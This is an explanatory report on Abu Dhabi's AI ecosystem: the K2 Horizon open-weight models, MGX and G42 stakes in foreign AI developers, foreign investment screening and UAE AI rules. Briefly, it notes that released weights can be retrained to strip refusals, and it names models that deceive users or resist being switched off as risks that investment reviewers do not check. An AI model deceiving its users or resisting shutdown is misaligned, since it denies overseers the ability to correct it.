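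The experts hold 97% of the model's parameters, so skipping most of them greatly reduces computation. Each token uses about 23.6 billion parameters. The model is therefore about as fast and cheap to run as a much smaller one, but has far more room to store what it learned in training.

A sparse model must keep all its experts in memory, because any of them may be used for the next token. The flagship's weights take up 706 gibibytes in their original format, so running it requires a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips. But it reads only about 47 gibibytes of weights for each token it generates, while the family's dense 32-billion-parameter model reads 62 gibibytes.

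In the 36-billion-parameter model, IFM also made part of the attention mechanism sparse (attention is how a model relates each token to the earlier ones). That model uses under 5 billion parameters for each token. *K2-Horizon* reports that it matches the dense 32-billion-parameter model, or comes within a few points of it, on every benchmark. This is probably the release's most interesting technical result, because IFM trained the two models on the same data.

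### How K2 Horizon compares with the leaders

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. The largest K2 Horizon model scored 47 on the index at launch, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). That is an impressive gain for one generation, but IFM started from a low base, and the Chinese laboratories were already well ahead.

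Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, recorded several of the index's scores in mid-August. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 57 in July, ranking third overall and first among open models, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. (Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 models are unrelated to MBZUAI's K2.) The table lists these scores alongside results IFM published for two of the benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions.

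| Model | Parameters | Artificial Analysis index, July to September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, from IFM | Humanity's Last Exam, from IFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, open-weight) | 2.8 trillion | 57 | not given | not given |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | 753 billion | 53 | 77.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | 1.7 trillion | 53 | not given | not given |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Chinese, open-weight) | 27 billion | 52 | 79.8% | 33.9% |
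| GPT-5.6 Luna (American, closed) | undisclosed | 52 | 80.9% | 39.5% |
| K2 Horizon, largest model | 375 billion | 47 | 70.2% | 32.0% |

Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, so a gap of a point or two means little, but K2 Horizon scored ten points below the best Chinese model and five below Qwen 3.8 27B, which has a fourteenth as many parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 13 points higher than the company's previous model, K2.6, which implies that K2.6 scored 44. K2 Horizon's score is therefore between those of the two Moonshot models, and much closer to K2.6's.

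The developer's own figures, taken together, give a similar picture. IFM claims in *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the flagship's model card (the information page published with a model), that the model matches or beats open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size. The claim is fair for Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters and loses to K2 Horizon on most of the tests. It is not true of GLM-5.2, which is twice K2 Horizon's size and wins 14 of the 17 tests for which the card gives both scores. K2 Horizon's clearest win over GLM-5.2 is on Toolathlon, a test of using software tools in long tasks, where it scores 65.3% against 59.9%. Its worst loss is on research-level physics, where it scores 8.6% against 20.9%.

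The card leaves out Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 27B. The card for the 32-billion-parameter model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-32B-Stage1-FP8*, does include Qwen 3.8 27B, which beats the K2 model on eight of nine tests, often by a wide margin. MBZUAI's launch statement nevertheless called the 32-billion-parameter model one of the most capable dense models for local use. IFM notes that the card describes an unfinished version, which may explain much of the gap, but the launch statement did not mention this.

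K2 Horizon looks better at small sizes. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, its 7-billion-parameter model solved 70.6%, compared with 50.8% for Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B, according to IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*. These are IFM's own results, but anyone with a good laptop can download the model and try to repeat them.

The gap to the best closed models is harder to quantify. Kimi K3 ranked third overall and first among open models in July, so at least two closed models were already more than ten points above the score K2 Horizon would get in September. Closed models have improved since. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on the day K2 Horizon came out. In mid-November, versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the top three places in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

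By late October, K2 Horizon's score had fallen from 47 to 31, almost certainly because Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version of the index with harder tests. The median for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters was 18, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. IFM is therefore a serious developer by the standards of open-weight models. Few countries outside the United States and China have an institute that could have made K2 Horizon, although it is behind the leading models from both.

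### Who paid, and for which chips

Abu Dhabi's government probably paid for K2 Horizon through its annual grant to MBZUAI, though the university's launch statement does not give a budget or name a funder.

IFM trained all six models on servers with eight NVIDIA H200s each, so the project relied on American hardware, whose export the US government controls. *K2-Horizon* describes the servers' processors, memory and network in detail, and mentions that other users share the cluster and that Amazon's storage service holds copies of the results. Its description of the cluster gives neither the total number of chips nor their location. IFM has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, but the chips could be elsewhere.

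The published training recipe allows a rough estimate of the training cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. The flagship has 23.6 billion active parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. If each H200 chip ran at 40% of its theoretical speed, that would take about 1.7 million chip-hours, or $5 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The same method gives about $20 million for all six models.

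The dense 32-billion-parameter model took almost twice as much computation to train as the sparse flagship, because it uses all its parameters on every token and was trained on more tokens. Yet its unfinished version scored 36.6% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 70.2% for the flagship.

The true cost must have been larger, probably several times larger. The estimate leaves out salaries, experiments, the final stages of training and the cost of generating about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for training. It also leaves out discarded work. Engineers returned the flagship to an earlier saved state 40 times during the main stage of training, usually because its error rate had suddenly jumped. Even so, the total was modest for a government that invests billions of dollars in foreign AI companies. Money is probably not the main reason K2 Horizon is behind the frontier, though the supply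 of chips may be one reason.

In October, Artificial Analysis listed the flagship's price through its one commercial host as zero, against a median of $1.15 per million output tokens for comparable models, so somebody else is covering the cost of running it. A free service helps a new model find users, and a state-backed institute can afford to support one for longer than most start-ups can.

### What IFM has published

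Most developers that describe their models as open publish open-weight models, which people can download and run without seeing how they were made. IFM promised a fully open model, which also comes with its training data, code and methods. On launch day its founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that the release was meant as a "reference point" for true openness, and that researchers could retrace the development and reproduce the results, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

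That was not yet true when Cornelißen (2026) checked the files the next day for *K2 Horizon*, an article on a German website. The weights were available under Apache 2.0, as promised, but the links to the two main training datasets returned an access error, and neither dataset was on IFM's list of public ones. The flagship's model card still listed the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as coming later. Cornelißen judged that IFM had announced the release before delivering all of it, and that this was not fraud.

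IFM's November technical report lists much more as public. The table's middle column shows what IFM's model cards and Cornelißen's check established in early September, and the right-hand column gives IFM's later account.

| Item | Early September 2026 | November 2026, according to IFM |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Available, but the 32-billion-parameter model was unfinished | Available for all six, though one table of results still labels the 32-billion-parameter model "Stage 1" |
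| Intermediate checkpoints | Public for the 7-billion-parameter model, according to its card; promised for the flagship | 380 across the six models |
| Data for the main stage of training | Link did not work | 21.6 terabytes in five datasets |
| Data for later stages | Link to the middle-stage data did not work | Only the software for producing similar data |
| Code | Promised for the flagship | 17 collections, covering data, training and testing |
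| Training logs | Promised | 58 training runs |

The right-hand column is based on IFM's own claims, and nobody outside IFM appears to have repeated Cornelißen's check since the November report. The column is quite likely to be accurate, because the report links to each item and a broken link would be easy to spot. The licensing also looks clearer than before. The European Open Source AI Index called the licences for K2 Think V2's datasets "complicated", whereas IFM has released four of the five K2 Horizon datasets under Apache 2.0 and the fifth under a similarly permissive licence.

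After the main training stage, the flagship trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective material, and then on demonstrations and practice tasks. IFM has released the programs that produced this material but not the material itself, and rerunning them will produce similar but not identical text. Safety researchers would especially want the missing data because these later stages usually do the most to determine how a model behaves with users, including which requests it refuses. Without this data, K2 Horizon is a little short of fully open, though it is still far more open than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, let alone the closed models.

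### What an outsider can and cannot check

With K2 Horizon, a foreign researcher can check much more than with a Falcon model, including several things that normally only the developer knows.

The weights are enough to check IFM's scores, since anyone with the hardware can run the same benchmarks. Researchers can also use them to look for dangerous abilities without asking permission or revealing to IFM what they are testing. The flagship needs an expensive server, but a compressed version of the 36-billion-parameter model runs in 26.5 gigabytes of memory on a desktop computer.

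With the main training data, a researcher could search for benchmark questions the model had already seen, which would inflate its scores. They could also find private information, copyrighted books or instructions for making weapons. With the intermediate checkpoints, they could find out when a worrying ability first appeared and check what data the model was being trained on at the time. No one outside OpenAI and Anthropic can do this with GPT-6 or Claude.

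The documents also let readers compare IFM's advertising with its measurements, which a company with closed models could have withheld. In September, MBZUAI said that a new technique for generating several tokens at once made its models roughly three times faster. The technical report gives 2.2 times as the best result, for the 7-billion-parameter model serving a single user. The gain was 1.5 times when the same model served 64 users at once, and only about 1.2 times for the smallest model.

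Fully reproducing a model would be a stronger check. By the same rough method as above, retraining the smallest model would cost about $60,000, which a university could afford. Retraining the flagship would cost millions, and few who have that money would spend it on confirming someone else's work. Without a full rerun, an outsider cannot be certain that the published data are complete and exactly what IFM used. But the logs and checkpoints would make a large deception difficult, because everything published would have to be consistent.

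IFM's openness makes its models unusually easy to inspect. But even if every file is genuine, the files do not show who approved the release, what objections anyone raised, whether IFM has a stronger unreleased model, or how government departments use the models. They also contain no information about TII's unpublished work or the systems that G42 sells.

IFM's openness may also not last. A laboratory that trails its competitors loses little by publishing its methods and gains attention, users and recruits. If IFM reached the frontier, its methods would be far more valuable, and Abu Dhabi's officials might want to keep them secret, or the United States might ask them to. TII set a small precedent when it released Falcon 180B under a stricter licence. Xing has presented openness as a matter of conviction, and the K2 line has become more open over time, but nothing obliges IFM to publish its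 next model the same way.

IFM cannot take back the models it has released. It could delete the files from Hugging Face, but everyone who had downloaded them would still have working copies, and Apache 2.0 gives them a permanent right to use and share the models. Cornelißen counted between 151 and 220 downloads of each model on the day after the launch, and one copy is enough to keep a model in circulation. This protects critics, because officials in Abu Dhabi cannot withdraw a model if a researcher finds something embarrassing in it. But it also means that IFM could not withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, or stop people from retraining it to remove its refusals. Checks meant to prevent such harm have to happen before release.

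## What do MGX and G42 own and build abroad, and who reviews the deals?

Abu Dhabi has not built a frontier model, but through MGX it owns stakes in three companies that have: OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. MGX also helps pay for the data centres that such companies need. G42 mostly sells AI services to foreign governments and plans data centres with local partners. American and European officials can review some of these deals on security grounds, but the reviews usually exclude small stakes without special rights and do not cover the safety of a developer's models.

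### Where MGX's money comes from

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), Abu Dhabi's leaders conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into AI, and want it to manage more than $100 billion. At first it relied on the emirate's own wealth through its founding partners, Mubadala and G42.

On 1 July 2026 MGX announced that it had raised $49 billion for MGX Fund I, its first fund for outside investors. Reddy reported in the newspaper Aletihad that the target had been $45 billion and that the fund had already invested in 14 companies. Abu Dhabi has exported capital for decades, so *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) describes the fund as a reversal that makes MGX look more like a global asset manager than a Gulf sovereign fund.

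*Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that MGX describes the investors only as institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Press reports say they include sovereign funds from the region and pension funds. MGX has not named them or said how much of the $49 billion came from other Abu Dhabi funds. That share matters because money from a fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs would not really be outside money.

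A large foreign pension fund that invested in an MGX fund would be a modest check on MGX. MGX does not appoint or pay the pension fund's managers, and they would normally receive regular reports on what the MGX fund has bought and what it is worth. But investors in private funds usually promise to keep those reports confidential. They also care mainly about returns, and their strongest sanction is to not invest in the next fund.

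The $49 billion also differs from the amount spent, because investors in a fund of this kind normally promise a sum and the manager calls for it as deals arise. MGX planned to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to 卜 in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, and at that pace the fund would last about five years. Official statistics do not make this distinction clear. In September 2026 Abu Dhabi's financial free zone reported more than $100 billion of AI capital, about half of it MGX's, and described the total as "deployed" in one part of its press release and "held" in another, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*.

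### The main holdings

The sums in headlines about MGX are nearly always totals for a whole funding round, which may have dozens of investors. MGX rarely discloses its own share. The table lists round totals and MGX's contributions separately. Its figures for the 2026 rounds come from Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), and those for Stargate and the infrastructure partnership come from *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

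| Holding | When MGX joined | Size of the whole deal | MGX's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024, March 2025, March 2026 | $6.6 billion, $40 billion, $122 billion | Undisclosed; co-leader in 2026 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | December 2024, January 2026 | $6 billion, $20 billion | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | February 2026, May 2026 | $30 billion, $65 billion | Undisclosed; a co-leader in February |
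| Data-centre partnership with BlackRock and Microsoft | September 2024 | $30 billion of equity, up to $100 billion of investment in all | Founding partner |
| Stargate, data centres for OpenAI in the United States | January 2025 | $500 billion planned over four years | One of four initial equity funders |
| TikTok's American joint venture | January 2026 | Company worth about $14 billion | 15% and a board seat |

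MGX also has investments outside AI, including a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which it paid for with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a Trump family business.

Few investors back three direct rivals, and EnterpriseAM noted that investors often treat funding one of these companies as taking sides. Abu Dhabi probably backs all three because nobody knows which will win, and each may one day supply models to the emirate's own companies. Sheikh Tahnoon may have another reason. A foreign official told two of the CSIS researchers that Sheikh Tahnoon expects AI to do any human job in the near future and considers this an economic and national security revolution. This account is second-hand, but it fits how MGX has invested.

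MGX's infrastructure investments may matter as much as its shares in AI developers. In October 2025, MGX, a BlackRock subsidiary and the partnership with BlackRock and Microsoft agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. The partnership by then included Nvidia and xAI. The deal was for the whole company, whereas MGX holds only stakes in the AI developers.

### How much of Anthropic does MGX own?

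An investor's percentage stake is the amount it paid divided by the company's "post-money" valuation, which is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. Anthropic is the best example because it sold shares twice in 2026 with MGX taking part, then listed on the stock market.

On 10 February 2026 MGX was in talks to invest "hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). Two days later Anthropic closed the round at $30 billion and a post-money valuation of $380 billion, as Singapore's sovereign fund, GIC (2026), a lead investor, announced. If MGX paid $500 million, it got:

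$500 million ÷ $380 billion = 0.13%

Even a $999 million investment would have bought only a 0.26% stake. MGX invested again in May, when GIC (2026) listed it among the "significant investors" but not the co-leaders.

The estimate of a 0.13% stake is hard to reconcile with MGX's reported gain from Anthropic's listing. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that value, a 0.13% stake is worth just under $2 billion. But the listing on 19 November left MGX with a paper gain of $20 billion, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). Varghese (2026) gave the same figure in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, and the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National called MGX a major winner in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald,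 2026).

At the offering price, a dollar invested in February was worth at most $3.95, a profit of $2.95. To make $20 billion at that rate, MGX would have had to invest nearly $7 billion, far more than hundreds of millions. Money invested in the May round, at a much higher valuation, would have earned less per dollar.

Either MGX invested much more than Bloomberg's sources expected, or its holding includes older, cheaper shares. The second explanation is plausible. In March 2024, a Mubadala company agreed to buy about $500 million of Anthropic stock from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when Anthropic was worth less than $20 billion. That bought nearly 3% of the company, compared with the 0.13% the same sum would have bought in 2026. Later share issues have reduced that percentage, but such a stake could still be worth well over $10 billion. MGX may have taken it over from Mubadala,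 or reporters may have added Abu Dhabi's holdings together. EnterpriseAM overlooked the 2024 purchase when it called Qatar's sovereign fund the only known Middle Eastern backer of Anthropic before February 2026.

Judging by the reported gain, Abu Dhabi probably owns between 1% and 2% of Anthropic, more than the tiny fraction the February reports implied. Anthropic's listing has not confirmed the figure, because American securities rules require a prospectus to list only directors, top executives and owners of more than 5% of a class of voting shares.

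### What rights came with the shares?

The Anthropic shares that a Mubadala company bought from FTX carried no voting rights. Anthropic has not publicly specified what MGX received in 2026, but its October filings with American regulators limit what any outside investor can do.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines 33 exhibits from the filing, including an investors' rights agreement. Such agreements normally entitle large shareholders to regular financial statements and to help with selling their shares on the market. The exhibits also cap Amazon's stake at 12% and give the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes of two charities that own shares. Amazon accepted the cap despite being an important supplier, so MGX is unlikely to have won real control with a much smaller holding.

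Anthropic's founders are likely to run the company indefinitely through their own special share, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. With employees' support, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, also lead their account of the filing with founder control. MGX has no known seat on Anthropic's board, and its votes alone could not block a decision by the founders.

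Besides voting, an investor can influence a company through a board seat, which gives it a say in choosing the chief executive and lets it see plans before outsiders do. MGX has a seat on the board of TikTok's American venture. MGX, Oracle and Silver Lake each own 15% of the venture, and ByteDance, the Chinese parent company, kept 19.9%. MGX's representative is David Scott, its chief strategy and safety officer. Silver Lake's is Egon Durban, who also sits on G42's board. Two of the venture's seven directors therefore have ties to Sheikh Tahnoon's companies. Two seats are well short of a majority, and Durban answers to his own firm, but they give MGX much more influence over the venture, which chooses what a large share of Americans watch, than it has over Claude or ChatGPT.

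Information rights are a milder form of influence. An investor that sees the accounts of three rival developers can compare their costs, growth and cash, and tell which of them will soon need money. These documents would not normally include model weights or training methods, so they help with investing and bargaining much more than they help engineers at IFM or TII.

The developer's need for its next round of capital can matter more than any of these, because it gives an investor influence without a contract. If a company must raise tens of billions of dollars every year and one fund has reliably supplied some of it, executives will think twice before they criticise the fund's owner, refuse to sell to its government or lobby against chip exports to its country, even if nobody at the fund threatens them. An outsider would have great difficulty detecting this influence, because the evidence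 would be what the executives did not say.

OpenAI is more exposed to this pressure than Anthropic. MGX has invested in it repeatedly, co-led its $122 billion round and helps to fund the Stargate data centres, so a dispute with Abu Dhabi could affect its funding and its supply of computing power. Mowshowitz says Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, and 界面 reported that the listing raised another $81.3 billion. Anthropic can now sell shares to anyone, but Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion and expects it to need more, so it may well go back to large investors.

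### The Amodei memo

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described this danger. The company at first ruled out Gulf money, partly for national security reasons, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). In 2024 it refused to let Saudi investors buy FTX's shares in Anthropic, though it did not stop Mubadala's company from doing so. In July 2025 Amodei told staff in an internal message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published parts of it.

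Amodei accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators, and was not happy about it. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. His main argument was that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of the $100 billion or more that the Middle East had to invest. He thought Anthropic needed to be at the frontier to influence how the industry develops.

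In the memo, Amodei said he wanted purely financial investment but objected to building very large AI data centres in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments might use them for military advantage. He conceded that potential investors in later rounds would gain some soft power, and that the largest sums might come with requests. He wrote that Anthropic would take what money it could get without conditions and refuse the rest.

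Anthropic then accepted Gulf investment, as the memo had proposed. Qatar's fund joined a $13 billion round in 2025, and MGX joined both of the company's rounds in 2026. Journalists have accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) asked how a company that wants to keep AI away from repressive governments can be partly owned by Abu Dhabi, which he calls a repressive dictatorship.

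The criticism is fair in principle, since Amodei more or less conceded it. But there is no public evidence that the money has changed Anthropic's behaviour. The founders' control and the small size of the stake make open pressure unlikely to work. The promise to refuse conditions is harder to assess, because only Anthropic and its investors know whether anyone has asked for them.

### What G42 and MGX build abroad

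MGX's largest European project is a campus of AI data centres at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Its partners are Nvidia, the French AI company Mistral and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. The four partners announced the campus in May 2025, with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first phase was to cost €8.5 billion, and they hoped to open the first part in 2028. The National (2026) described it as one of the largest AI campuses in Europe.

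G42's newest agreements are in Greece. On 22 October 2026 G42 and five of its companies signed memoranda of understanding in Athens, which Yovchev (2026), in *G42 in Greece*, went through one by one:

- Khazna, which builds data centres, and Core42, which runs cloud services, will explore an "AI factory" with Copelouzos Group, a Greek energy and infrastructure company.
- Inception42 will explore AI agents for the Greek government, including tools to support cabinet meetings and track the government's priorities.
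- Presight will demonstrate AI for collecting waste and monitoring water pipes, using synthetic and public data, and will look at public safety in city transport.
- M42, a health company, will work with a science park on genomics and on linking collections of biological samples.

Nearly every verb in these agreements is "explore" or similar. They don't require anyone to spend money, and some may come to nothing. But the agreement with Inception42 deserves more attention than its modest wording suggests, because software that supports cabinet meetings would be close to the centre of the Greek state.

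G42's dealings in Greece involve the UAE government, as they do in Abu Dhabi, so a Greek official negotiating with the company is in practice dealing with a foreign government as well as a supplier. The UAE's trade ministry led the visit, and Sheikh Khaled, the Crown Prince and AIATC's vice-chair, met the Greek prime minister the same day. Mansoor Al Mansoori, who has been a member of both ATRC's board and the Executive Council, spoke for G42 as head of its international business.

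G42's "digital embassy" offer tries to make this less worrying for customers. It is for governments that want to use AI now but lack data centres of their own. Trends MENA's *G42 launches ‘digital embassies’ model to help governments deploy sovereign AI* explains the idea, which G42 promoted at the World Economic Forum in Davos:

1. The customer's government signs a legal agreement with the country where the data centre stands. That country accepts that the customer's law applies to the data inside, much as a host country respects a foreign embassy.
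2. The customer decides who may see the data, where it may go and how long the operator keeps it.
3. Core42 turns these decisions into technical controls through a system called Greenshield, which manages access, security and records for audits.
4. If the work moves to another data centre in the network, which covers North America, Europe and the UAE, the controls are meant to move with it.

One precedent is Estonia, which keeps copies of important state data in Luxembourg under an agreement between the two countries that protects the site from searches. But Estonia controls its own systems there, while a G42 customer would rely on Core42 to run the controls honestly. The customer's law may forbid Core42 to look at the data but does not technically prevent it from doing so. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds would help with stored data, but less with data that a model is processing.

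A foreign government with enough expertise could make inspecting Greenshield a condition of buying it. The inspection would be independent, because Abu Dhabi would not appoint the auditors and the customer could cancel the contract. But it would cover only that customer's service, and many governments short of data centres are also short of people who could carry out the audit.

### How American screening works

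The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments under the Treasury. It can examine a foreign purchase, attach conditions to it or ask the President to block it. A case goes through these steps:

1. Jurisdiction. The committee can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. It can also review a smaller investment in a business with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, but only if the investor gets at least one of three things: access to technical information that is not public, a board or observer seat, or a part in important decisions beyond voting its shares.
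2. Filing. Most filings are voluntary. A few are compulsory, for example when a foreign government has a substantial interest in an investor that is buying 25% or more of the votes in a sensitive business. The committee can also open a case that nobody has filed.
3. Assessment. Officials ask whether the investor has the intention and ability to do harm, whether the American business has weaknesses that it could exploit, and how bad the consequences would be for national security. They have 45 days for a first review and normally up to 45 more for an investigation.
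4. Outcome. The committee clears the deal, negotiates conditions, or sends the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide.

The assessment of an Emirati investor would probably focus on its ties to China. G42 told the CSIS researchers that in November 2023 it had sold its passive stakes in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, and that it had scrapped up to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware. But the stakes reportedly went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. An American official would want to know whether G42 had cut its ties to China or only moved the stakes to a related company.

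### Why small stakes escape

MGX's investment in Anthropic shows how a multibillion-dollar stake can avoid review. MGX's one or two per cent does not give it control of the company, which the founders control. Anthropic probably counts as a sensitive business, but CFIUS can review a small investment in such a business only if the investor also gets a board seat, access to technical information or a part in decisions. MGX has no known board seat, financial statements do not count as technical information, and voting ordinary shares does not count as taking part in decisions. Unless a private agreement gives MGX further rights, CFIUS has no power over the investment, whatever its value.

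The rule has a sensible purpose, since the United States wants foreign capital and a passive investor has few ways to steal technology. President Trump's investment policy of February 2025 keeps the country open to passive investment from all foreigners and promises a faster process for investors from friendly countries. The rule's weakness is that it is based on an investor's legal rights and does not account for a company's dependence on the investor's money. The committee can review a 0.1% investor with an observer seat, but not one that supplies a crucial part of every funding round without any formal rights.

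In 2024 G42 agreed to buy another $335 million of shares in Cerebras, the American chip company that helped to train Jais, and the companies notified CFIUS. They later made the shares non-voting and argued that CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction. The case still held up Cerebras's plans to list on the stock market until CFIUS cleared the investment in March 2025. This suggests that CFIUS takes G42 seriously, and that an investor that mainly wants a close relationship with a supplier is willing to give up votes.

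The American government approved the TikTok joint venture, in which MGX would own 15%, by a different route. CFIUS had investigated ByteDance's ownership of the app years earlier, and in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring a sale. President Trump decided in September 2025 that the planned joint venture satisfied that law. The debate was much more about how much influence ByteDance would keep than about what Abu Dhabi would gain.

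Little is publicly known about reviews of the remaining deals, because the law makes CFIUS filings confidential and the public usually learns of a case only when a company discloses it. No review of MGX's investments in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI is publicly known. CFIUS would normally examine a deal like the purchase of Aligned Data Centers, which transfers a whole American infrastructure company to a group with a foreign state investor. The committee generally has no power to review new construction, because there is no existing business to buy, so MGX's part in Stargate may not have needed a review.

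### European screening

In the European Union, each national government screens investments under its own law and decides whether to allow them. It tells the other governments and the European Commission about cases that may affect them and considers their comments. The Commission can give an opinion but cannot block a deal. To judge whether an investment threatens security or public order, officials consider whether a foreign state controls the investor, how the deal would affect critical infrastructure and technology, and who could get access to sensitive data. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on tighter rules that will require every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive fields, including AI.

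France requires approval when an investor from outside the EU takes control of a French company in a sensitive field or acquires more than 25% of its voting rights (10% if the company is listed). The Fouju campus may not have met these conditions because it is a new project, and no French decision on it is public. The French government is more a partner in the project than a neutral reviewer, since its investment bank is a shareholder and President Macron promoted the campus as a success for France.

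Greece passed its first general law on screening foreign investment in 2025. The October memoranda contain little to review under that law, because G42 has not bought shares in a Greek company or started building anything. A review becomes more likely if the AI factory goes ahead as a joint company. The agreements on government software may never need one, because selling a service is not an investment, even when the buyer is a ministry and the service supports its cabinet.

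### Do the reviewers look at model safety?

CFIUS and its European counterparts examine the investor and what it could gain access to. They can require a company to keep data in the country, keep foreign shareholders away from source code, or put a security officer on its board. They do not normally check whether an AI model is dangerous, for example whether it helps people make weapons, deceives its users or resists being switched off, and they have no routine procedure for doing so.

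This follows from the purpose of screening. CFIUS can act only on a risk that arises from the foreign investment itself. If a Claude model could help someone produce a pathogen, blocking MGX from owning 1% of Anthropic would not make the model any safer. A flaw in software that Presight might sell to a Greek city would fall under the EU's AI and data-protection laws, and the officials who apply those laws do not decide who may own Presight.

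## Which AI rules apply inside the UAE, and do they bind state-linked developers?

The UAE has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. No known rule requires a developer there to test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The main binding constraint on developers is a 2021 personal data law, which exempts government bodies and which nobody has properly enforced. The law probably doesn't apply to TII or MBZUAI, but it formally covers G42.

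### Is there a general AI statute?

As of December 2026, the UAE appears to have no AI act. *AI in the UAE* (2025), a survey by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists only strategies, ethics guides and older laws on copyright, cybercrime and data. Albous and Anouze (2025), in *From Vision to Validation*, likewise found that governments in all six Gulf monarchies had published many AI documents, few of them binding, and had scattered the binding provisions through laws on other subjects.

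The closest thing to a new statute is a law on AI in the health sector. GovCon Exec reported that the federal Cabinet approved it in May 2026 and that it covers data governance, safety standards and patients' rights. A federal law needs further steps after Cabinet approval, and there is no sign yet that this one is in force.

Officials write strict rules where they see a specific danger. A 2023 Dubai law requires anyone running a driverless vehicle on the emirate's roads to have a licence from its transport authority, which can also inspect the vehicle. Health applications that process Abu Dhabi patients' data need authorisation from the emirate's health department. The dangers of a general-purpose model are harder to define than those of a car, but the country has officials who can run a licensing system.

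| Instrument | Is it binding? | Who enforces it? | Who is exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Charter, 2024 | No | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Law on future projects, 2018 | Yes, but it mainly gives the Cabinet a power | The Cabinet | Projects that the Cabinet temporarily excuses from federal rules |
| Data protection law, 2021 | Yes | The UAE Data Office, now part of the AI and Data Authority | Government bodies, government data, security and judicial data, and free-zone companies with their own data law |
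| Data rules of Dubai's financial free zone | Yes | The zone's data protection commissioner | Most companies outside the zone |
| Data rules of Abu Dhabi's financial free zone | Yes | The zone's data protection commissioner | Most companies outside the zone |

### The Charter and the 2018 licensing law

The federal government issued its Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence in June 2024. Latham & Watkins lists its twelve principles as closer ties between people and machines, safety, less algorithmic bias, privacy, transparency, human oversight, accountable governance, technological excellence, human commitment, peaceful coexistence with AI, access for everyone, and respect for laws and treaties. Endorsing these principles does not require a developer to run any safety tests.

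The Charter could still have some force through contracts. If a ministry wrote the Charter's principles on safety and human oversight into a supplier's contract, the supplier would have to follow them or lose the work. The threat of losing work would be serious for companies that depend on state money, but no such contract is public.

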